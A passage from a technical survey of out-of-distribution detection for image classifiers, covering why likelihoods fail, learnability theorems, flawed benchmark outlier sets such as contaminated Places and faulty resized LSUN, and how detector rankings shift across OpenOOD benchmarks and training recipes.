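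Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed flagging inputs whose densities are unusually high or unusually low. In the Gaussian example, the point with the highest density is the origin, an image of 3,072 zeros. Real samples almost never come near it, because their lengths cluster around $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55. A typicality test would flag the origin because its density is too high. This approach caught the outliers in several of the cases where density had failed. Li and colleagues reply that typicality depends on the quantity chosen for the test. The origin's length is extremely atypical, but the average of its values is typical, because that average is close to zero for real samples too.

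Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath blame errors in the models, because they find it implausible that the outliers of interest lie where the true ID density is high. The true distribution of CIFAR-10 images should give house numbers almost no density, but a model can give them high density with almost no increase in its training loss. Suppose a model put 99% of its probability on a good model of CIFAR-10 and 1% on the house-number model from the table. Its loss on a CIFAR-10 image would rise by only 0.015 bits, out of about 10,600. House numbers would still get about 2.06 bits per dimension, compared with 3.46 for CIFAR-10 images, so the model would assign them a much higher likelihood.

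A model's errors depend on its design. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels, which are much the same in many kinds of picture. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, can fail too. Li and colleagues scored images by how well a diffusion model trained on ImageNet removed noise from them. The model detected iNaturalist images fairly well but failed badly on textures, which it often reconstructed accurately even though it had not trained on them.

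Zhang and Wischik conclude in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that detectors should use a likelihood ratio, with a proxy for the unknown outlier distribution. The relative Mahalanobis distance already has this form, since it subtracts the distance to a Gaussian fitted to all the training data. The proxy is an assumption about the outliers, and Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that some such assumption is unavoidable.

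### When is detection learnable?

Learning theory can make this dependence on assumptions precise. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, consider a learner that receives $n$ labelled ID examples and no outliers, and must choose a classifier that can also answer "OOD". The error of a classifier $h$ is a weighted average:

$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

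Here $R^{\text{in}}$ is the error on ID inputs, $R^{\text{out}}$ is the error on outliers, and $\alpha$ is the weight on outliers. Detection is learnable if some algorithm $A$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R^{\alpha}(A(S)) - \inf_{h} R^{\alpha}(h)\Big] \le \epsilon(n) \quad \text{for all } \alpha \in [0,1]$$

where $S$ is the training data and $\epsilon(n)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The same $\epsilon(n)$ must work for every pair of ID and outlier distributions under consideration. Ordinary classification can meet this standard with no restriction on the data distribution. Fang and colleagues proved that OOD detection cannot, unless the available classifiers are so limited that they all flag the same inputs.

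One obstacle is that ID data and outliers can overlap. Suppose ID values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and outliers evenly from 0.5 to 1.5, so that the two are equally dense between 0.5 and 1. A detector that accepts inputs in this region misses half the outliers, and one that flags them rejects half the ID inputs. If 10% of inputs are outliers, accepting gives a 5% error rate and flagging gives 45%. If 90% are outliers, these rates swap. No single choice is close to the best in both cases, and the share of outliers can't be estimated from the training data, which contain none.

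Removing the overlap is not enough either. Fang and colleagues proved that detection remains unlearnable if three conditions hold:

- For every possible input, some available classifier flags it.
- Some available classifier accepts infinitely many inputs.
- The set of classifiers has a finite VC dimension, meaning that there is a limit to how many points they can split into ID and OOD in every possible way.

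A finite VC dimension, which common neural networks have, normally makes classification learnable. It doesn't guarantee that OOD detection is learnable, because outliers can fall in the gaps between training examples. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened this result by allowing the learner to choose any detector. They show that if we assume only that in-distribution and OOD data don't overlap, no method can guarantee an error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ for every pair of distributions, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of outliers. With 10% outliers, this bound is 9%, only slightly better than the 10% error from accepting every input.

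Fang and colleagues also found cases where detection is learnable. They studied detectors built from fully connected ReLU networks, including those that use the MSP, ODIN or energy score. When ID and OOD data don't overlap, detection is learnable with a large enough network if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible images of CIFAR size. A detector could satisfy the theorem by memorising every ID image and flagging the rest, which would take an impossible amount of data.

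If there are only a finite number of possible ID distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when, for each ID distribution, a single classifier comes close to the lowest possible error both on the ID data and on every outlier distribution that might occur with it.

The case closest to practice is a gap between ID data and outliers. If every outlier lies more than a known distance $\tau$ from every possible ID input, a detector can safely accept anything within $\tau$ of a training example, and it covers more of the ID data as examples accumulate. Fang and colleagues note that the nearest-neighbour detector succeeds under this condition if the input space is bounded and closed and the ID classes are learnable. Garov and Chaudhuri assume only a known limit on the size of the region that ID data occupy. Without that limit, the method still works given enough examples,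 but no fixed number is enough for every distribution. They also proved that detection is learnable without a gap if the two distributions don't overlap and the density of one can't change too abruptly.

These results cover far-OOD detection better than near-OOD detection, where in-distribution data and outliers may overlap. Fang and colleagues call the feasibility of near-OOD detection an open question. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports mostly similar results with AUROC as the measure of success.

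The gap must also exist in the space where the detector measures distance. Dogs and cats look different, but their features overlapped in the three-class network, so the guarantee for far-OOD inputs would not apply there. However, the theorems concern the worst case over many distributions, so a detector can still do well on particular outliers without any guarantee. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data and benchmarks may have favourable properties.

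### Detecting mistakes instead

Someone who only wants to know whether a classifier's answer is wrong may not care whether the input came from another distribution. Shao, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, fitted a generative model to a classifier's features and found that errors tended to occur where the features had low probability. They used this to detect ordinary mistakes on test data, images altered to fool the classifier, and OOD inputs.

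By this standard, some of the errors that Li and colleagues describe are less serious. Flagging an ambiguous ID image is reasonable if the classifier is likely to mislabel it, and accepting a blurry image of a dog is right if the classifier still recognises it as a dog. The MSP suits this task fairly well, as Hendrycks and Gimpel's test on CIFAR-10 suggested. But an input from an unknown class always gets a wrong label, so if a classifier with no dog class confidently labels a dog as a truck, that is a missed error under either definition.

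### What broad pre-training adds

A network pre-trained on a wide range of images learns features that it would not have needed just to tell its final classes apart. Li and colleagues accept that this helps. In their tests of the MSP, the FPR@95 on ImageNet-OOD was 77% for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet and 56% for the large DINOv2 model. On textures, the figures were 66% and 48%.

They also compared 54 networks with different designs and pre-training. Up to about 75% accuracy on ImageNet, more accurate networks were generally better detectors. Above that, detection performance differed more among networks with similar accuracy, and pre-training data mattered more. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21K had much higher AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, but the ImageNet-OOD images come from ImageNet-21K. These networks had probably trained on the outliers they were later tested on, so their results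 don't show how well they would detect unfamiliar ones. Such pre-training still helps a developer who can predict the likely outliers.

Better features don't solve the problem of choosing which ones to use. For example, the image-text models rejected most outliers only when someone supplied the outliers' true names.

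## Are the benchmark test sets valid?

AUROC and FPR@95 are valid measures of OOD detection only if the outliers in the test set really are outliers and differ from the ID images only in content. If some of them show trained classes, a detector's score drops when it correctly accepts them. If they also differ in some irrelevant way, such as the software used to resize them, a detector can improve its score without detecting any new content. Several popular test sets have one or both of these faults.

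### Outlier sets that contain trained classes

Researchers have long used Places, a collection of scene photographs, as a source of outliers for ImageNet, but its "hayfield" category overlaps with the ImageNet class "hay". Other images happen to include an ImageNet class, such as an aeroplane in a picture labelled "sky". For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein checked 400 random images from each of the common outlier sets, skipped the unclear cases, and counted the images that showed any ImageNet class.

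Rozumnyi and colleagues later measured how much this matters for EVA02-L, a large vision transformer pre-trained on other images. For each set they report the lowest FPR@95 among 21 detectors, first on the full set and then on the images that survived the check:

| Outlier set | Images showing a trained class | FPR@95, full set | FPR@95, checked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |
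| Species (plants, animals, fungi) | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| SSB-easy (ImageNet-21K classes) | 53.4% | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| SSB-hard (ImageNet-21K classes) | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| ImageNet-O (ImageNet-21K classes) | 20.2% | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| OpenImage-O (web photographs) | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

The checked sets have only 151 to 383 images each, so a single figure in the last column could be off by several points. But the FPR@95 fell on all eleven sets that Rozumnyi and colleagues compared, from an average of 22.6% to 12.2%.

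Suppose a detector flagged every true outlier in Places and accepted 95% of the images that show a trained class, the same share as for ordinary ID images. Those images make up 59.5% of Places, so its measured FPR@95 would be 0.95 × 59.5%, or about 57%, even though it missed no true outliers. EVA02-L's measured FPR@95 was only 25.3%, so its detector must have flagged more than half of the images that show a trained class, and the test counted each of those flags as a success. A better network that recognised more of the background objects would get a worse score.

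Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a flying fox in front of some oranges. Orange is an ImageNet class, but flying fox is not. A ViT recognised the oranges and so accepted the image, which counted as an error. A ResNet-50 classified the animal as a squirrel monkey, but with so little confidence that it flagged the image, which counted as correct. Their rule that an image is ID if a trained class appears anywhere in it is debatable, though, because someone looking for unfamiliar animals would want the flying fox flagged.

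Contamination also makes detectors harder to compare. Removing the ID images from each of the four contaminated sets plotted helped the Mahalanobis detector more than it helped the MSP, so the contamination had hidden part of the difference between them.

### NINCO

Their replacement is NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. More than half of the classes come from Species, and the rest from food, household and scene collections and from the web. The three researchers inspected every image themselves, with a ViT's five most likely ImageNet classes shown beside it as a reminder of what to look for. They removed any image in which an ImageNet class was even partly visible, and any doubtful case. They also interpreted the class names broadly. For example, the scientific name of ImageNet's orangutan class covers only the Bornean species, but they don't count a Sumatran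 orangutan as an outlier.

NINCO's 64 classes were chosen to be varied and difficult, since nobody can draw a random sample of everything a classifier might meet. An average over NINCO therefore depends on that choice, and the NINCO paper recommends reporting results for each class. These vary enormously. A pre-trained ViT with the Mahalanobis distance had the best average of all the combinations tested, yet it accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals as in-distribution, often confusing them with sea lions. It also accepted 84% of the donuts, which it often took for bagels, and 73% of the chicken quesadillas, which it often took for burritos. The pictures do contain enough information to tell the seals apart, since a ViT trained to name ImageNet-21K classes, which include fur seals, recognised 92% of them.

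The 17 synthetic tests that Müller and Hein used also come from this study, and many good detectors failed some of them. On a ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, the Mahalanobis distance and ViM accepted every plain black, white and grey image, while the MSP rejected them all. ViM and the plain and relative Mahalanobis distances each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. Yet the relative Mahalanobis distance was one of the few methods that beat the MSP fairly consistently on NINCO. Detectors need to be tested on both NINCO and the synthetic images, since a covered lens or a broken camera can produce a black image.

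### Resizing that gives the outliers away

Two of the most popular outlier sets for CIFAR-10 were shrunken copies of Tiny ImageNet and of LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. Liang and colleagues had released them along with ODIN. Tack and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, noticed that a faulty resizing step had left artificial noise in both. To find out how much this gave away, they built a detector with no neural network at all. It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels,

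$$\mathrm{TV}(x) = \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{neighbours}} (x_i - x_j)^2$$

and flags an image if this total is far from the average over the training images. A smooth row of pixels such as 10, 12, 14, 16 has a total of 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. A noisy row such as 10, 16, 9, 15 has 36 + 49 + 36 = 121.

They then made new versions of both sets with a standard resizing function and compared AUROCs, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data:

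| Outliers | Pixel differences only | MSP of an ordinary classifier | Their own trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, original resizing | 95.7% | 90.7% | 97.5% |
| LSUN, new version | 44.1% | 87.5% | 90.3% |
| ImageNet, original resizing | 90.5% | 88.3% | 97.6% |
| ImageNet, new version | 52.8% | 87.4% | 93.3% |

The pixel score beat a trained classifier's MSP on the original sets but was close to chance on the new ones. The new sets also contain different pictures, so the resizing may not be the only cause of the drops in the last two columns, but the pixel score's fall to near chance is hard to explain without it.

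The pixel score also reached 85.9% on house numbers, which have no such fault. This is probably because close-ups of digits are smoother than photographs of animals and vehicles. House numbers are still a standard far-OOD set for CIFAR-10, but a good result on them is weak evidence that a detector recognises new kinds of object.

Zhang and colleagues left the two faulty sets out of OpenOOD v1.5. They reviewed the test sets used in more than 100 papers from leading conferences and found that several of the papers had used unrealistic or faulty data of this kind.

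### Credit for covariate shift

Even without a processing error, outliers from another collection usually look different from the ID images, and a detector can use that difference. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested how well a detector could do using style alone. They took the first layer of a small network for handwritten digits and kept only the mean and standard deviation of each channel's activations, which mostly reflect style. A score based on how usual these values were had an average AUROC of 99.8% on printed letters and clothing, compared with 96.1% for the MSP, and was almost perfect on textures, objects and scenes. A detector can therefore do very well on this benchmark without recognising digits.

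Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to remove the difference in style for ImageNet. They took their outliers from ImageNet-21K, since the same collection process had produced ImageNet itself. From its classes they removed:

- the ImageNet classes, and every class above or below one of them in the WordNet hierarchy (the class "frozen dessert" includes ice cream, for example);
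- all living things, because WordNet classifies them inconsistently;
- classes that look the same in photographs, such as viola and violin.

ImageNet-OOD has 31,807 images in 637 classes. It is probably not as clean as NINCO. Choosing the classes took 20 hours, with 50 random images viewed at a time, and the final review took six hours. If one person reviewed every image in those six hours, they had about 0.7 seconds for each.

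They used this set to compare two kinds of images that were equally unlike ImageNet: covariate shift, represented by the drawings, sculptures and other renderings of ImageNet classes in ImageNet-R, and new classes, represented by their own outliers. They measured each image's distance to the closest ImageNet image, using a network trained without labels on a separate collection, and split both sets into 100 groups by distance. At the same distance, the energy score, ViM and ReAct detected the renderings more easily than the new classes, and the difference was statistically significant.

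One photograph shows the effect. A ResNet-50 recognised an ostrich with almost 100% confidence, and all the detectors ranked the picture as more familiar than over 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. When the researchers zoomed in, the network still answered "ostrich" with 98% confidence. MSP ranked the zoomed-in picture above 95.3% of the outliers, but energy score ranked it above only 83.7%, ViM above 61.6% and ReAct above 61.4%. One hand-picked picture doesn't show how often this happens, but the comparison by distance suggests that it isn't an isolated case.

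They also ran detectors on five ResNet-50s with random weights. An untrained network has learned no classes, so a detector should do no better than chance. That was true on ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors ranked blurred ImageNet photographs as less familiar than ordinary ones, and very noisy photographs and ImageNet-R renderings as more familiar. Some of the response to blur and noise therefore comes from the network's structure and the pixels, before any learning. This test can't measure how much of that response remains after training.

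The table gives average AUROCs over 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. In the last column, the detector has to separate ImageNet-R renderings, which count as ID, from the new classes:

| Detector | ImageNet against OpenImage-O | ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% |
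| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% | 35.0% |

ASH-B beats the MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but is slightly behind it on ImageNet-OOD, where no detector in the study beat the MSP by as much as one point. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky conclude that the newer detectors' advantage came mostly from covariate shift. Harder outliers could also have shrunk the gaps, since every detector did worse on ImageNet-OOD. The last column is stronger evidence for their view. The newer detectors are all worse than the MSP in that column, and more than half the time each ranks a drawing of a known object as less familiar than an unknown object.

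Part of the maximum logit's remaining advantage over the MSP was also undesirable, because it came from ranking misclassified ImageNet images higher rather than ranking outliers lower. This helps when every ImageNet image counts as ID, but it makes the classifier's mistakes harder to catch. When the researchers counted misclassified images as ones to flag, the MSP scored 86.9% and the maximum logit 84.1%.

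### Full-spectrum evaluation

Standard tests leave out altered images of known classes, so they don't penalize a detector trained on dogs for flagging every blurry dog. Yang, Zhou and Liu proposed full-spectrum evaluation, which adds such images to the ID side and leaves the outliers unchanged. In their digit test, they added scanned postal digits and photographed house numbers to the handwritten digits. AUROC against letters and clothing fell from 96% to 36% for MSP and from 99% to 32% for the energy score. Both detectors scored the letters, which have the same black background as the training digits, as more in-distribution than the house numbers.

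This version of the test is severe because house numbers make up 57% of its ID images, and a small network trained only on handwritten digits on a plain background can't be expected to classify many of them correctly. Flagging the ones it misclassifies is useful.

The same question arises with ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues added three sets to the 45,000 ordinary ImageNet test images: 10,000 photographs with blur, noise and similar corruptions, the ImageNet-R renderings, and ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of photographs of the same classes. The near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than ten points, and that of the MSP on a ResNet-50 fell from 76.0% to 60.8%.

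An AUROC over a mixed ID set is the average of the AUROCs of its parts, weighted by size. The altered images, which include 30,000 from ImageNet-R and 10,000 from ImageNet-V2, make up 50,000 of the 95,000 ID images. For the overall AUROC to be 60.8%, the MSP's AUROC on the altered images alone must be about 47%, which is slightly worse than guessing and close to the 48% for renderings in the table above.

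The ResNet-50's accuracy fell too, from 76.2% on the ordinary images to 54.4% on the mixture, which implies that it classified only about 35% of the altered images correctly. A detector that flags the 65% that the ResNet-50 misclassified scores lower in a full-spectrum test, even though flagging them keeps wrong answers from the user. The test therefore suits someone whose classifier is accurate on altered images or who wants to count new classes, but it overstates the problem for someone who wants to avoid wrong answers.

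The drop is still worth reducing, and two approaches partly help. MOS, which groups the classes and detects outliers group by group, had the smallest drop among the detectors that Zhang and colleagues tested, from 72.9% to 66.2%. Training on distorted copies of the images also helped. AugMix, which mixes several distortions of the same picture, raised the full-spectrum AUROC of the MSP from 60.8% to 63.1%. It raised the AUROC of SHE, a detector that compares an input's features with a stored pattern for its class, from 61.2% to 69.7%, the best near-OOD result in the full-spectrum test.

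Yang, Zhou and Liu tried to remove style from the score itself by subtracting the style score from a score based on the last layer's features. Their method reached an AUROC of 88% on letters and clothing in their digit test, compared with 36% for the MSP. But it did worse than the MSP in the standard test, where style helps.

### Outliers from inside ImageNet

NINCO's images come mostly from outside ImageNet, so a detector may still benefit from differences between the two collections. ImageNet-OOD's images come from the ImageNet project, but they belong to different classes and were gathered with different searches. Rozumnyi and colleagues found outliers that had gone through exactly the same process as the ID images, because they were mislabeled images in ImageNet's validation set.

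They started from *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), a project that relabelled all 50,000 validation images. Its annotators had assigned no class to 2,597 of them, marking 2,123 as uncertain and 474 as showing no ImageNet class. Rozumnyi and colleagues examined each of these again:

1. For every image they collected a description written by a language model, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, the ImageNet classes that an image-text model rated most similar, and the classes that annotators often confused with the original label.
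2. Two annotators judged the image separately. It counted as an outlier only if they could name what it showed, that thing was not an ImageNet class, and no ImageNet class was visible anywhere else.
3. If the two disagreed, a third annotator joined them. The image got a verdict only if all three agreed.

One picture labelled "electric ray" in ImageNet actually showed a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish. The annotators confirmed 655 outliers of 522 kinds. Another 962 images contained an ImageNet class, and 980 remained ambiguous. Of the 474 images that the earlier annotators had marked as showing no ImageNet class, 197 did show one. People evidently also find it hard to judge that an image contains none of a thousand classes, and a single round of checking does not guarantee a clean outlier set.

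The 655 images form Fi-ImageNet-1k. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight classifiers on it, each with 21 detectors. The table gives the best FPR@95 for four of the classifiers:

| Classifier | NINCO | ImageNet-OOD | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 59.4% | 64.1% | 80.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 26.3% | 35.5% | 69.2% |
| EVA02-L | 16.9% | 18.8% | 65.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 18.1% | 38.4% | 64.4% |

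The 64.4% was the lowest for any combination of classifier and detector. Moving from the ResNet-50 to EVA02-L cuts misses by more than two thirds on NINCO but by only a fifth on Fi-ImageNet-1k.

EVA02-L may have had an advantage on ImageNet-OOD, because its training included ImageNet-21K labels. The evidence for such an advantage is weaker on NINCO. Bitterwolf and colleagues found no clear difference in the benefit of ImageNet-21K pre-training between NINCO classes that also occur in ImageNet-21K and the other NINCO classes.

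Fi-ImageNet-1k is small, which gives its results a margin of error of about four points, but the gap between EVA02-L's results on this set and on NINCO is 48 points. To check the effect of size, Rozumnyi and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples of 655 images from each of the older sets, and the average result over the samples was within 0.13 points of the result for the full set. The small size matters more for choosing between good detectors, because the best results of the top six classifiers all lie between 64.4% and 69.2%. Each of these results is also probably a little too high, since it is the best of 21 detectors on the same test images.

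The set is also selected for difficulty. The people who checked ImageNet's labels mistook every image in it for a trained class, and more than half show a close relative of the class on the label, such as another breed or species. The 65% therefore estimates how often a detector misses outliers that can fool a person, and would be a poor guide to how often it misses a random upload. This selection has the advantage of not targeting the weaknesses of a single network, as ImageNet-O does by using images that a particular ResNet-50 classified confidently.

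Difficult images are also more likely to have wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a set of 10,980 difficult images, and estimated that at least 36% are mislabelled. If some of the 655 images did contain an ImageNet class, a detector would again be penalized for accepting them. But such errors could hardly explain the results. Suppose EVA02-L accepted 95% of the mislabelled images and 16.9% of the true outliers, its rate on NINCO. For its overall rate to reach 65%, about 62% of the images would have to be mislabelled, despite a check that required unanimous agreement. The tests with negative labels also suggest that labelling errors are not the explanation, since one image-text model accepted only 6% of the images once it was given their true names.

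## Does a detector that does well on one benchmark do well elsewhere?

Clean test images make a single comparison fair, but a developer also needs to know whether the best detector would still be best with another classifier or other outliers. This was hard to judge for years because researchers paired ID data and outliers in so many ways that few published results were comparable. Zhang and colleagues built OpenOOD v1.5 largely to make results comparable.

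### How OpenOOD v1.5 compares detectors

Many detectors have settings to tune. Liang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues tuned theirs on images from the test outlier sets, which tends to make results look better than they would be on new outliers. OpenOOD v1.5 supplies separate validation outliers, whose classes don't occur among the test outliers. These are 1,000 Tiny ImageNet pictures from 20 classes for CIFAR and 1,763 OpenImage-O pictures for ImageNet. The software tries each setting on the validation data, then tests the detector with the one that gave the highest AUROC.

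In the first version of OpenOOD, some training outliers shared classes with the test outliers, and each method's results came from a single training run. Version 1.5 removed this overlap and reports the mean and spread of three runs, except on the full ImageNet, where the post-hoc detectors use a pretrained network that anyone can download.

The validation and test outliers aren't completely separate. Tiny ImageNet supplies both the validation outliers for CIFAR and one of the two near-OOD test sets, and OpenImage-O similarly supplies both validation and test outliers for ImageNet. The classes differ, but the photographs come from the same source, so tuning could still favour a detector that responds to the look of that source.

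### How the order changes

The table gives near-OOD AUROCs for eight post-hoc detectors. The first two columns come from a ResNet-18 and the last from a ResNet-50.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% | 83.3% | 76.0% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 82.5% | 75.9% |
| ReAct | 87.1% | 81.9% | 77.4% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 82.4% | 78.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 81.6% | 71.1% |
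| ViM | 88.7% | 78.7% | 72.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 61.9% | 55.4% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% | 82.6% | 77.0% |

Zhang and colleagues report results for 19 post-hoc detectors on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. ASH ranks 16th on CIFAR-10 and first on ImageNet, while nearest neighbours falls from first to 15th. The rank correlation between the two lists is only 0.28. Random variation between training runs can't explain ASH's poor result on CIFAR-10, because it is 13 points behind the MSP there and the standard deviation over the three runs was about one point for ASH and a quarter of a point for the MSP.

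The ranking of detectors can change even when the outliers stay the same. ImageNet-200 and ImageNet use identical outlier sets but differ in the number of classes and the network. ASH is a point behind the MSP on ImageNet-200 and two points ahead on ImageNet.

Methods that change the training can do well on one benchmark but not on another as well. RotPred, which also teaches the network to recognise the angle of rotated pictures, reached 92.7% on CIFAR-10, better than any post-hoc detector. On ImageNet it reached 76.5%, half a point above the MSP.

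The Mahalanobis distance scores 55.4% on ImageNet, which is close to guessing, but that result comes from one ResNet-50. When Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on their mislabelled ImageNet images, a detector from the Mahalanobis family was the best, or within 2.3 points of the best, for each of eight classifiers. Müller and Hein found that part of the difference between networks comes from the lengths of their feature vectors.

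### What has changed since 2023

The public leaderboard, OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), went online in June 2023. In January 2026 the site listed 40 methods, and its only news item was the launch. Newer results are mostly scattered across the papers that introduce new methods. HyperAI's *Out Of Distribution Detection On Near Ood*, which collects such results, lists two for near-OOD detection with a ResNet-50: 81.4% for SCALE and 84.0% for ISH. Both come from Xu and colleagues, and ISH changes how the network trains.

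These figures are well above ASH's 78.2%. However, Zhang and colleagues had already raised ASH to 82.2% by using a network trained with AugMix's distorted images, so part of the apparent progress could come from better network training. SCALE also lost its lead on the small images of CIFAR-10, where it did worse than the plain energy score in Guglielmo and Masana's tests.

Results copied from earlier papers add to the confusion. *Catalyst* (2026) mixes them with reproduced results in its main ImageNet comparison, which gives the Mahalanobis distance an average FPR@95 of 49% over four outlier sets, better than nearest neighbours at 54%. Sun and colleagues, using the same kind of network and the same four sets, measured 87% for Mahalanobis and 55% for nearest neighbours, which reverses the ranking. The two Mahalanobis figures must come from different versions of the method or different settings.

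### Chance and training recipes

How much a detector's results vary between training runs depends heavily on the metric. Over repeated training on CIFAR-10, the MSP's near-OOD AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.25 points. *RankOOD* (2025) reports an FPR@95 of 48.2% for the MSP, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points, and 76.2% for ODIN, with a standard deviation of 6.1 points. The MSP's AUROC is almost four points higher than the Mahalanobis distance's, but their FPR@95 figures, 48.2% and 49.9%, are too close to show which is better when runs vary this much.

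The choice of classes also affects which detector does best. Open-set researchers usually average their results over five random splits of a dataset's classes. *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) uses 1,000 such splits per dataset to estimate how often each method would win a five-split comparison. ODIN usually had the best chance, but OpenMax and temperature scaling each had a substantial chance of winning. On Tiny ImageNet, measured by AUPR, every method, including the plain baseline, had more than a 15% chance.

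Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) re-tested detectors in *Why Out-of-Distribution detection experiments are not reliable* and found that small experimental details change how the detectors rank. In one experiment, they compared three variants of the same ResNet designs and got unstable detection results across the variants.

Training on ImageNet takes a lot of compute, so most studies use downloaded networks and can't report how results vary between training runs. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), which runs on OpenOOD's code, uses two such networks and notes that they do not count as independent training runs. Results can also depend heavily on which network is downloaded. In *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025) found that the newer networks in torchvision, a standard software library, classify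 ImageNet more accurately than the older ones but are much worse at OOD detection. They traced the drop to the training recipe and its effect on the maximum logits. OpenOOD's example code loads the older ResNet-50, so someone who picks the newer one can't rely on the published ranking.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) is broader, testing 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50s that differ only in training recipe. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in a revised version of *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, summarize its finding that no detector was best for every recipe. Average AUROC rose with classification accuracy up to the original recipe, then fell slightly for recipes that gain accuracy by blending training images, such as MixUp and CutMix.

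### Can anyone predict the winner?

If the best detector depends on the network, measurements of the network might identify it. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested this with 22 scores on two classifiers, a VGG-13 (an older convolutional network) trained from scratch and a pre-trained vision transformer that they fine-tuned. They used four sets of small images as ID data and grouped the outlier sets into near, mid and far by their distance from the ID images in CLIP's feature space. They then found every score that was statistically indistinguishable from the best.

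The MSP and similar scores were best at catching the classifier's own mistakes on both kinds of network. On VGG-13, the energy score and the maximum logit most often did best for near outliers. As the outliers became more distant, the best scores were those based on feature geometry, such as CTM, which compares an input's features with the typical features of its predicted class. On the transformer, however, no score was consistently best for near outliers. For more distant ones, the best scores mostly measured how much of the feature vector lies outside the usual directions, as ViM's residual does.

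The two networks differ in their degree of neural collapse, the tendency late in training for the feature vectors of each class to shrink towards a single point and for the class means to spread out evenly and line up with the weights of the last layer. VGG-13 was close to this state, but the transformer was not. Across trained networks, those with more similar values on eight measurements of collapse also tended to have more similar rankings of detectors, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70.

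Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then trained a simple model to predict, from these eight measurements alone, which scores would be competitive. They fitted it on the VGG-13 networks and applied it to ResNet-18s, where it listed about eight of the 22 scores for each network. They judged a list by its regret, the gap in performance between the best score on the list and the best of all 22:

| Outliers | Always using CTM | Eight random scores | Predicted list |
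|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2.08 | 1.46 | 0.93 |
| Mid | 3.56 | 1.38 | 0.88 |
| Far | 2.57 | 1.43 | 0.50 |

CTM was the best single choice, and the predicted list cut regret by 55% to 80% compared with CTM. A random list of eight scores also cut it by 30% to 61%, so much of the gain comes from having eight options. These figures are calculated using the best score on each list, which a developer would still have to identify.

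The prediction also did not generalize far. For 47 ImageNet networks and for fine-tuned transformers, a random list of detectors did about as well as the predicted one. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that the measurements work well for choosing detectors only across closely related convolutional networks.

### Counting mistakes and outliers together

Rankings also conflict because detection and accuracy are separate goals. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) compared two ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100, one in the ordinary way and one with CutMix. The CutMix network was slightly more accurate and better at detecting handwritten digits, but its MSP was worse at separating its correct answers from its mistakes. Neither AUROC nor accuracy shows which network a user should prefer.

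They propose to accept an answer only if it passes two thresholds, one on an OOD score and one on a confidence score such as the MSP. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of accepted inputs and TA the number of accepted ID inputs with the correct label. Precision is the share of accepted inputs with the correct label, and recall is the share of all ID inputs that the system both accepts and labels correctly. The F1 score combines them:

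$$F_1 = \frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}} = \frac{2\,\text{TA}}{|\mathcal{A}| + |\mathcal{D}_{\text{ID}}|}$$

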